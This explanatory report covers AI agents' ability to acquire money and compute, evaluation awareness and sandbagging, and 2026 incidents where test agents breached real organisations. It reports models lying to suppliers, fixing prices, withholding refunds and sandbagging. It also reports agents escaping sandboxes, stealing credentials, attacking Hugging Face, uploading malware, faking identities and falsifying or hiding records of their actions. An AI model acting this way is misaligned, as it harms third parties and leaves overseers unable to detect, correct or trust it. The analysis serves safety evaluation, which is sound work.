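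The profit was $218, or less than 8 cents per contract examined. Both figures could mislead, because the $4.6 million comes from contracts already known to be vulnerable, and the profit depends on just two finds, so another valuable flaw would have raised it substantially. The models tested are also old, and a more capable or cheaper one could do much better on the same contracts. A real thief would still have to convert the stolen funds into a form of payment that a server company accepts.

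### Could an agent pay for its own running?

Andon Labs publishes what it costs to run some models through a simulated year. Subtracting the starting $500 from each model's final balance and dividing by 365 gives a daily gain, which can be set against the API fees and against the rent for a machine running all day:

| Model | Gain per simulated day | API fees per simulated day | Hourly rent the gain would cover |
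|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $41.14 | $2.22 | $1.71 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $38.16 | $0.28 | $1.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $23.93 | $1.30 | $1.00 |

All three could easily pay their API fees. But an agent that buys access to its own model from its developer depends on an account the developer can close. An agent running a copy of its own weights would have to rent hardware and pay for it even when idle, and Vending-Bench agents exchange only about 8 to 16 messages per simulated day.

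Suppose one data-centre chip rents for $2 an hour. Keeping it running would cost the agent $48 a day, more than any of the three gained a day. A large model might need eight chips, or $384 a day, and even the $63,000 human strategy brings in only about $171 a day. The agent could instead rent the eight chips for two hours a day, at $32, which Astra's gain would cover and Opus 5.5's would not. It would then need something to restart it each day. It could also run several businesses from the same hardware.

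Measured real-world earnings fall further short. GPT-6.2 Astra's businesses lost an average of $28 a day each, before counting any rent for the model's own hardware. Freelance work looks more promising. At $200 a job and a 21 per cent acceptance rate, an agent would need about eight attempts a week to pay for one chip, if it could find the clients and one chip were enough to run it. A small model would be cheaper to run, but it would probably win fewer jobs.

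### Misconduct in the pursuit of profit

In these trials, models have lied, fixed prices and kept money they owed. Andon Labs counts a false statement to a supplier as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. By this standard, Opus 5.5 lied when it cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower prices. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not been charged for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. In its notes, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

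Price-fixing was common among earlier Claude models. Futurism describes a cartel in which Opus 4.6 helped push the price of water to $3. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model at one point identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar schemes. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with competitors and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across the six games.

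Opus 5.5, by contrast, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it continued to lie to suppliers and refuse refunds. An evaluator who checked only for collusion would have missed this behavior.

In other simulations, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This plan resembles, on a very small scale, the power-seeking that evaluators worry about.

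A model can score well without misconduct. GPT-6 Astra made the most money, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. A developer that selected models by profit alone might therefore unintentionally select for some dishonesty.

The instructions explain some of this behaviour. The agents were told that only their bank balance counts, so the results show what models do under heavy pressure to make a profit, and a model with ordinary instructions might behave better. Still, nobody told the agents to lie. Andon Labs found the behaviour by reading the agents' reasoning, notes and emails, and could not have detected any of it from the final balance alone.

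### What a profit or a loss implies

A model that fails at running a legitimate business may still be able to get money by crime. The agents in *Make Me a Million-Bench* had to offer easy refunds and something that customers couldn't get from a chatbot. A fraudster can make money without a good product or repeat customers if victims pay before they notice the fraud. In the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 faked an architectural image with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model. Human judges could catch this by opening the 3D file. The researchers' automated judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9 per cent, while human judges put it at 6.3 per cent. A hurried client might be as easy to satisfy as the automated judge.

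An agent that steals resources can also avoid most of the costs. The agents in the Palisade experiments paid no rent for the computers they broke into, so the budget above would not have constrained them. In one of the 2026 testing incidents, Claude Mythos 5 searched for means of payment, and a score for running a shop does not measure that behavior.

A profit in simulation also does not show that a model could earn money outside it. Vending-Bench gives the agent an employer, an address, a machine and a bank account. Even *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which had real customers, supplied the accounts. All seven models that AISI tested on RepliBench failed the identity check. Astra also declined to accept websites' terms of service, which would keep a law-abiding agent from opening many accounts for itself.

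Some of the simulated profit might also disappear outside the simulation. Real customers who don't get a refund can ask their bank to reverse the payment, and a payment company may close the account of a business with too many of these disputes. A supplier that discovers it has shipped goods without being paid can send a bill or refuse the next order. Paying only $8.54 in refunds may have helped Opus 5's balance in the Arena, but a real business that treated its customers this way could lose its ability to accept payments.

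## Experiments on whether tests understate models

An agent that lost money in a business trial might have made some with a better scaffold or more computing power (weak elicitation). It might also have recognised the trial as a test and behaved differently (evaluation awareness), or done badly on purpose (sandbagging). All three can produce false negatives, but current evidence is strongest for weak elicitation, then evaluation awareness, then sandbagging. Experiments have repeatedly shown that ordinary test settings miss abilities that models have. Models also often suspect that they are being tested, though it is much less clear how far this changes the results. There is little evidence so far that any model has sandbagged without being given a reason to.

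### Better scaffolds and larger budgets

A better scaffold can improve performance as much as a better model. On a public software engineering benchmark, AISI compared the strongest models in a simple scaffold with outside developers' strongest agents. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent. Even the newest model in a simple scaffold did not match the best agent of the previous generation. A developer that used only a simple scaffold could therefore have underestimated its model by about a generation. The gap had narrowed by late 2025, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds mattered less or the benchmark had become too easy.

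More recent work has focused on the *token budget*, the amount of text a model may read and write before the test stops it. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments, run with the security company Irregular, in which models got up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a hacking task. Older models had usually stopped improving long before that limit, because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Models released in November 2025 kept improving, and about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average attempt cost about $10, so a thief or a small company could easily afford token budgets that many evaluators had not tested.

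AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from mid-2026, found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which matters particularly for autonomous planning. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the 80 per cent time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The horizon had also grown about 60 per cent faster over the past year when measured at the larger budget than at the smaller one. A developer that tested only at the smaller budget would have underestimated both the ability and its rate of growth.

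Larger budgets do not help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks outside hacking, and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The average gains, in points, were:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
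|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the comparison starts from the large budgets evaluators already use for them. AISI reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench is a better counterexample, since more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference.

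Repeated answers raised success rates on every benchmark, but those figures count a model's best answer, which the model cannot always identify. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the first or last answer instead, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repetition added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points when the models received feedback from the software on whether each answer was right.

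Agents trying to get money or a server usually receive that kind of feedback too, so tests of resource acquisition may be among the most sensitive to a small budget. None of these experiments measured this effect directly, and AISI's evidence comes mainly from hacking and software tasks.

### Allowing for what the test missed

No evaluator can try every scaffold and budget, so cautious evaluators add a margin to their results. The right margin depends on how fast scores are still rising. In a July note, METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is enough when extra spending hardly changes it, but that a measure must account for spending when the returns are high.

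On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. That is a gain of roughly 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings, and on the same trend the model would reach about 35 per cent with 100 million tokens. An evaluator who could test with only 2 million tokens would need a margin of 25 points just to cover a budget of 50 million. AISI is working on ways to make such forecasts from runs with small budgets, which would be very useful if they prove reliable.

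Test scores also need a margin for refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts every refusal on its biology tests as a success to get a conservative upper bound. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63 to 90 per cent, above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80 per cent. OpenAI also warns that its scores are a lower bound because better prompting, further training or longer runs could raise them, but it does not estimate by how much.

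Any fixed margin will probably become too small. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, and tokens keep getting cheaper. Suppose a developer set a threshold at an eight-hour horizon and measured a two-hour horizon when testing with 2.5 million tokens. That fourfold margin would be too small if the larger budget raised the horizon sevenfold, as it did in AISI's hacking tests.

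### How researchers measure suspicion of a test

Nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks it is being tested. The simplest approach is to search its chain of thought for remarks about being tested, but this misses any suspicion the model does not write down. Evaluators can also ask the model whether it thinks it is being tested, but *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that the question is itself a sign of a test.

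A more ambitious method uses the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) applied it to six open-weight models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference between the two sets of activations to define a direction from "real user" to "evaluator". They could then score any new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction.

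In all six models, the score rated a benchmark question as more test-like than a real conversation over 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. This was measured at each model's best layer (one of the successive stages of its computation). Yet the models rarely mentioned a test. A separate model judged 3,000 answers from each and found no sign of suspicion in at least 93.9 per cent of them. The correlation between a prompt's score and whether the model commented on being tested stayed below 0.19, little better than a random direction would give.

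This does not prove that the models silently believed they were being tested. The benchmark questions also differed from the conversations in subject and style, and the score may partly reflect those differences. At some layers, the score was less accurate than guessing. The experiment shows that searching the chain of thought and reading the activations can produce very different results, so an evaluation that reports only one of them is incomplete.

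The internal distinction also doesn't seem to come only from safety training. Heidari and colleagues found it in two Olmo models, whose intermediate versions are public, before any training to act as an assistant, and it became clearer after the first round of that training. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports that it grows predictably with size across 15 models, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. If that pattern continues, the problem will get worse as models grow.

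### How common suspicion is

The best-known figures come from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and their primary source is OpenAI's system card. At a very high reasoning setting, 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples included a statement that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's rate at the maximum setting was 50.6 per cent. Press reports such as 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026) attribute the 27.7 per cent to the "previous generation", but Astra's immediate predecessor was GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had no access to that model's chain of thought, so there is no matching figure.

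Apollo had three days to test Astra in six environments. In one of them, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because the testing time was so short and Astra showed so much suspicion that it was being tested.

Models show less suspicion of being tested when the test resembles ordinary work. OpenAI had Astra take over 54,218 tasks from its employees' past coding sessions, with simulated tools. Astra voiced suspicion in 9.6 per cent of them and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8 per cent, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original sessions. 新智元 reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, showed awareness of being tested in 77 to 95 per cent of cases when a test posed an obvious safety conflict, and in 25 to 67 per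 cent when the evaluators presented the task as ordinary engineering or research.

Some evaluators have started to discount their own results. Anthropic chose not to report full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected it to be suspicious even when it did not say so. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March, and its main disagreement was that it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. The 43 per cent that cheema reported for Mythos 5.2 in November suggests that the problem persists.

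### What an agent can learn inside a sandbox

Removing the clues that could make a model suspect it is being tested proved difficult in an experiment that AISI published on 20 April 2026. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes how the institute put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform and asked it to find out how and why it was there. At first, the agent's only network access was through internal connections to language models.

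The agent identified AISI from domain names in the network settings and security certificates. It learned an employee's full name from a username. One request returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had trained for its research, which the agent used to work out an accurate history of the institute's projects. It also inferred that it was being tested. AISI hardened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same facts. When AISI hid its internal addresses behind an intermediary, the agent connected directly to outside services and read the certificates there.

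The experiment shows that evaluators cannot rely on keeping a determined agent ignorant of its surroundings. Removing still more detail might not help, because, as AISI notes, an unusually empty computer is itself a clue. Containment is also at risk, since an agent that knows how its sandbox connects to the outside has a better idea of how to get out. But AISI had told the agent to look, so the experiment does not show that agents investigate their surroundings during an ordinary test, or that they behave differently once they know where they are.

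### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

A model that writes that it may be in a test might still act as it would have otherwise. The remark could reflect one consideration among many, or come after the model had decided what to do. In AISI's tests of Astra, which OpenAI's system card also reports, the model often considered whether its environment was simulated and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. AISI could not tell how much this affected the model's actions. Models can also be wrong about whether they are in a test, as in the 2026 incidents where they called a real target simulated.

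OpenAI tries to distinguish *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about grading, reward or monitoring, from *oversight gaming*, in which a model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. Another model reads the chain of thought to tell them apart, and OpenAI acknowledges that this does not establish cause and effect.

A model could change its behaviour in response to features of a test without writing that it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI warns that reasoning about oversight may not stay visible in the chain of thought as training continues. A low rate of stated suspicion is therefore weak evidence that a test was valid.

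Experiments that remove or induce a model's belief that it is being tested are more informative. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, describes one in which researchers removed passages that mentioned a test from a model's reasoning, and covert behaviour increased. This is the most direct evidence that suspicion of a test can hide misbehaviour, though editing a model's reasoning also puts it in a situation it would not otherwise encounter.

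The instructions given with a task can also affect whether a model recognises it as a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that open-weight models were more likely to recognise a test when the task was implausible, while realistic detail in the scenario mattered less. Removing instructions for the models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated this awareness. The researchers also trained a model to behave differently in tests, and could separate its internal signals for recognising a situation from those for choosing an action. This is consistent with a model being able to recognise a test without acting on it.

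Heidari and colleagues instead induced the belief by pushing the activations of four models towards the "evaluator" end while the models wrote their answers. Suspicion in the text rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the internal direction has some influence on what models say. But the researchers measured only statements about testing, and strong pushes sometimes produced empty or garbled answers.

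In a related experiment, OpenAI tested how telling Astra about a monitor changed its behavior. OpenAI first told the model to attack a planted target, and a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added a sentence telling Astra about the monitor, the model wrote much less reasoning, sometimes none, although nobody had asked it to hide anything. The monitor then missed a substantial share of the attacks, but a monitor that also had access to the model's actions still caught them all.

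Some evidence suggests that suspicion of being tested does not account for most good behaviour. In OpenAI's simulated coding sessions, Astra received 34 serious flags for misbehaviour, 53 per cent fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. If Astra had behaved well mainly when it said it suspected a test, this advantage should have shrunk when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had said so, but it was about 57 per cent. The totals were small, however, and unstated suspicion could still have played a part.

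Almost all of this concerns propensity. Unless it is trying to hide what it can do, a model that recognises a capability test has no obvious reason to do worse and might try harder.

### Underperforming on purpose

Models can sandbag when instructed to, and the newest can hide it well. OpenAI asked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor looking specifically for sandbagging in the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's cases but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. On coding tasks, it caught none of Astra's. The first stage of OpenAI's regular monitoring, which also sees a model's actions, caught 2.1 per cent of the coding cases. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

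Knowing about the monitor did not alone make Astra hide its sandbagging. But models can now more easily underperform without revealing it in their written reasoning. AISI found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Using the chain of thought to detect sandbagging relies on the model needing to write down its plan, and for some tests it may not need to.

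Human auditors with plenty of time have not done much better. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team of researchers trained five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging without knowing how the first team had trained them.

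After 160 hours of work, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two that were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and wrongly flagged all three that weren't. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. They would have averaged 2.5 by tossing a coin. Reading the models' activations worked better than reading transcripts, but unusual behavior in the models that weren't sandbagging caused false alarms.

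Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question was enough to restore the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some models that had not been sandbagging, so the auditors still could not tell which were which. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to tell them apart and can use the score after training. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training as a precaution.

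The remedy worked only when the demonstrations came from the same kind of task, and models that sandbag for reasons of their own may be harder to correct than models that respond to a password. The demonstrations came from a stronger model, and no stronger model exists to provide them for the most capable one. A person can easily write a demonstration for a multiple-choice question instead, but demonstrating how to run a business for a month, or how to copy a model despite good security, would be far harder.

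All these models underperformed because researchers had instructed or trained them to. There is much less evidence of unprompted sandbagging. In December 2025, AISI said that it had not yet seen evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. Yet Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid having its abilities removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. The two findings are compatible if "spontaneously" means without any incentive, because Apollo's test gave GPT-5 an incentive to do badly. Apollo also found that the goals in a model's instructions strongly influenced how deceptive it was. The GPT-5 result shows that a model may choose to underperform when it has a reason to, but it is unknown how often a model would have such a reason outside a designed test.

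Sandbagging is therefore the least supported of the three explanations for a missed risk, but the lack of known cases offers only limited reassurance because monitoring could miss them. If a model sandbagged on 50 coding tasks and OpenAI's first-stage monitor had an independent 2.1 per cent chance of catching it each time, the monitor would miss all 50 about 35 per cent of the time.

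## Incidents during safety testing in 2026

In the sandbagging experiments, researchers usually told a model to misbehave and then checked whether anyone could detect it. A harder, unplanned test came in 2026, when agents from at least four developers took unauthorised actions against real organisations during routine tests and some training runs. The record of who noticed and how late they did so is the most direct evidence available on whether test environments reveal such behaviour.

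### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The best-documented case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, as developers usually do for such tests. The agents worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended each to work alone.

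The problems had begun two months earlier, during training on tasks unrelated to hacking. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes a spreadsheet task from 8 May that it had unintentionally made impossible, because the agent could not open the linked files it needed. The agent tried to reach the internet but failed. On 12 May, another agent, which was missing a file of protein data, left a note requesting it on a shared internal service that agents used to download software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board.

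OpenAI staff saw parts of this several times. In late May, an internal team observed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responding staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the download service as a message board. They advised that the run did not need to stop.

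On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. This time responders found that agents had taken administrator control, so they took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter access. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents were back on the internet with a new message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant, although colleagues had seen it in May.

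On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them. From 11 to 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took more credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also used a computing environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal as an outside base. The agents therefore obtained accounts, credentials and computing power that nobody had given them.

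Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reports that the company's own monitoring, which uses language models to separate real signals from noise, had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. When it tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used an open-weight model instead.

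OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned agents' activity inside its own infrastructure rather than the attack on Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the evaluation that day. They connected the agents' activity to the attack on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. In its first public account on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was accurate for OpenAI's own network, but by then Hugging Face had detected, contained and disclosed the attack on its systems.

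### What the agents were trying to do

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

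The agents planned as a group. One of them set up several lines of work and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. OpenAI found that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is close to what evaluators fear most about resource acquisition, that a model will gather resources because they are useful for almost anything.

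OpenAI first said the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Many already had the answer to their task but expected the program to check as well whether they had found it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

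Agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions, again to fool the scoring program rather than people. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two groups may have examined different records, but the difference between the findings matters because investigators rely on transcripts to reconstruct what happened.

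Most of the agents were stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If that figure counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved: (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700). Agents that are stuck also work for longer, which gives them more time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to take part. The figures don't separate the effect of frustration from the effect of time.

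The independent investigation mainly covered the week of the attack. It left out the earlier events in training and OpenAI's response, so the account of the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of old test runs and, on 30 July, disclosed three incidents. It has since reported a fourth. In each one, Anthropic had given a model a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it must break into a fictional computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that this was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to Willison (2026), the security company Irregular was hosting that environment.

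In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it realised they were real. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

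Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. The run is a clear example of resource acquisition as a step in a longer plan. The model needed an account to publish the software and an email address to open the account. It concluded that it needed a phone number to get the address, and the number cost money. It tried to use other people's credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When neither worked, it found an email service that didn't require a phone number. Fifteen real systems installed the software, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

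A test of only the model's ability to obtain money would have recorded a failure here. The plan still succeeded because the model found a free substitute, which is a different branch of the fault tree. The run is also good evidence of planning, since the model had to work out that it was stuck, and where, before it could choose another route.

GovTech reports that neither Anthropic nor the organisations affected by the first three incidents detected the activity at the time. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) places those incidents between April and July.

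The January incident was discovered only in August, while Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR to study. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

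The wider search is much more reassuring than the original one, but it was designed to find agents that had reached the internet. If an agent misused Anthropic's internal systems and its transcript contained no public web address, that transcript might not have reached the second stage of the search. OpenAI's message board, for instance, began inside OpenAI's own network.

The first search found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Most of the other runs probably had no open connection to misuse, so this rate mainly reflects how often someone made the configuration mistake and does not show that such behaviour is rare.

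### The AI Security Institute

AISI had its own incident at the end of July, while comparing two "cyber ranges" (simulated networks for testing hacking skills). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that targeted real people or organisations or otherwise went beyond the limits of the test.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access so that they could download tools. They had not escaped from a sandbox, and none of them tried to break into AISI's other systems. The open access made the test more realistic, but it also meant that there was no filter to block the agents' connections to outsiders or log attempts to get past it. Logged attempts would have been one of the most likely sources of an early warning.

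In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the challenge. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone publicly objected to the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. Another agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

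The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended only on someone's vigilance.

Anthropic reported that Claude never tried to conceal its actions in the four incidents the company investigated. That finding does not cover AISI's tests, which Anthropic had not yet assessed and in which the same Mythos 5 model did try to conceal its actions.

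### Other cases

Less is public about the remaining cases. In early August, Meta confirmed that a configuration mistake by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report that the model was Muse Spark 1.1. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test by Irregular because the site's address matched a fictional target's.

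Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during another of Irregular's tests. Willison quotes reports that Google learned of this in July but disclosed it only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said it had not disclosed the intrusions earlier because Gemini had done no harm and had ended each one as soon as it found that the company was real.

In September, outside researchers also discovered that OpenAI agents in web research training had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. The earliest test edits dated from 11 May. The same researchers reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, another public software library, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation then searched its own sites and found unauthorised edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of data queries.

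Anthropic disclosed more incidents on 9 October. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes the *New York Times* as reporting that Anthropic's agents had tried to get into several government websites, filled out visa applications, and sent the Philadelphia police a fake tip about a homicide. There were 20 applications, all incomplete. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one to May and the other 19 to August, after Anthropic had disclosed its first three incidents. Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026) reports that the disclosure led the US government to require AI companies to report such incidents.

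### How long it took to notice

The table gives the detection lag for each case in which the dates are known at least roughly.

| Case | First out-of-scope action | Recognised | Detection lag | Means of detection | Was the monitoring built to watch the agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: messages between agents | 12 May | 27 June, but staff let the run continue | 46 days | General security tool | No |
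| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face, as noticed by OpenAI | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Alert about other activity, then contact with Hugging Face | No |
| The same attack, as noticed by Hugging Face | 11 July | 13–16 July | 2 to 5 days | Hugging Face's AI-assisted security monitoring | No, it was built to catch intruders |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.6 | January | August | About 7 months | Gathering old transcripts for METR | No |
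| Anthropic: three other incidents | April to July | Late July | Up to about 4 months | Search of old transcripts | No |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | General security monitoring | No |
| Google | May | July | About 2 months | Not public | Not public |
| Anthropic: government websites | May | By 9 October | Up to about 5 months | Not public | Not public |

For OpenAI, the lag depends on what counts as recognition. The staff who responded on 27 June could have stopped the run and knew that supposedly isolated agents were communicating, but did not consider it serious. The lag was 68 days if measured to the 19 July alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluation, or 72 days if it also includes the time since the failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May.

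In the cases where the means of detection is known, the first alarm never came from a system designed to watch the agents in the test. When anyone noticed while the agents were still active, general security tools had picked up side effects such as scanning, a crashed service, odd use of credentials or data leaving the network. An agent that did the same things more quietly might not have triggered those tools. The table probably understates the typical lag, because it cannot include incidents that nobody has found yet.

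OpenAI lacked alarms, but it also responded slowly to an alert it did receive. The alert came on 27 June, a day after agents in that evaluation had taken administrator control of the download service, which was a shorter delay than AISI's three days. But AISI declared an incident and stopped everything within an hour, while OpenAI's staff let the run continue for another week, until the service crashed, and only then discovered the loss of administrator control.

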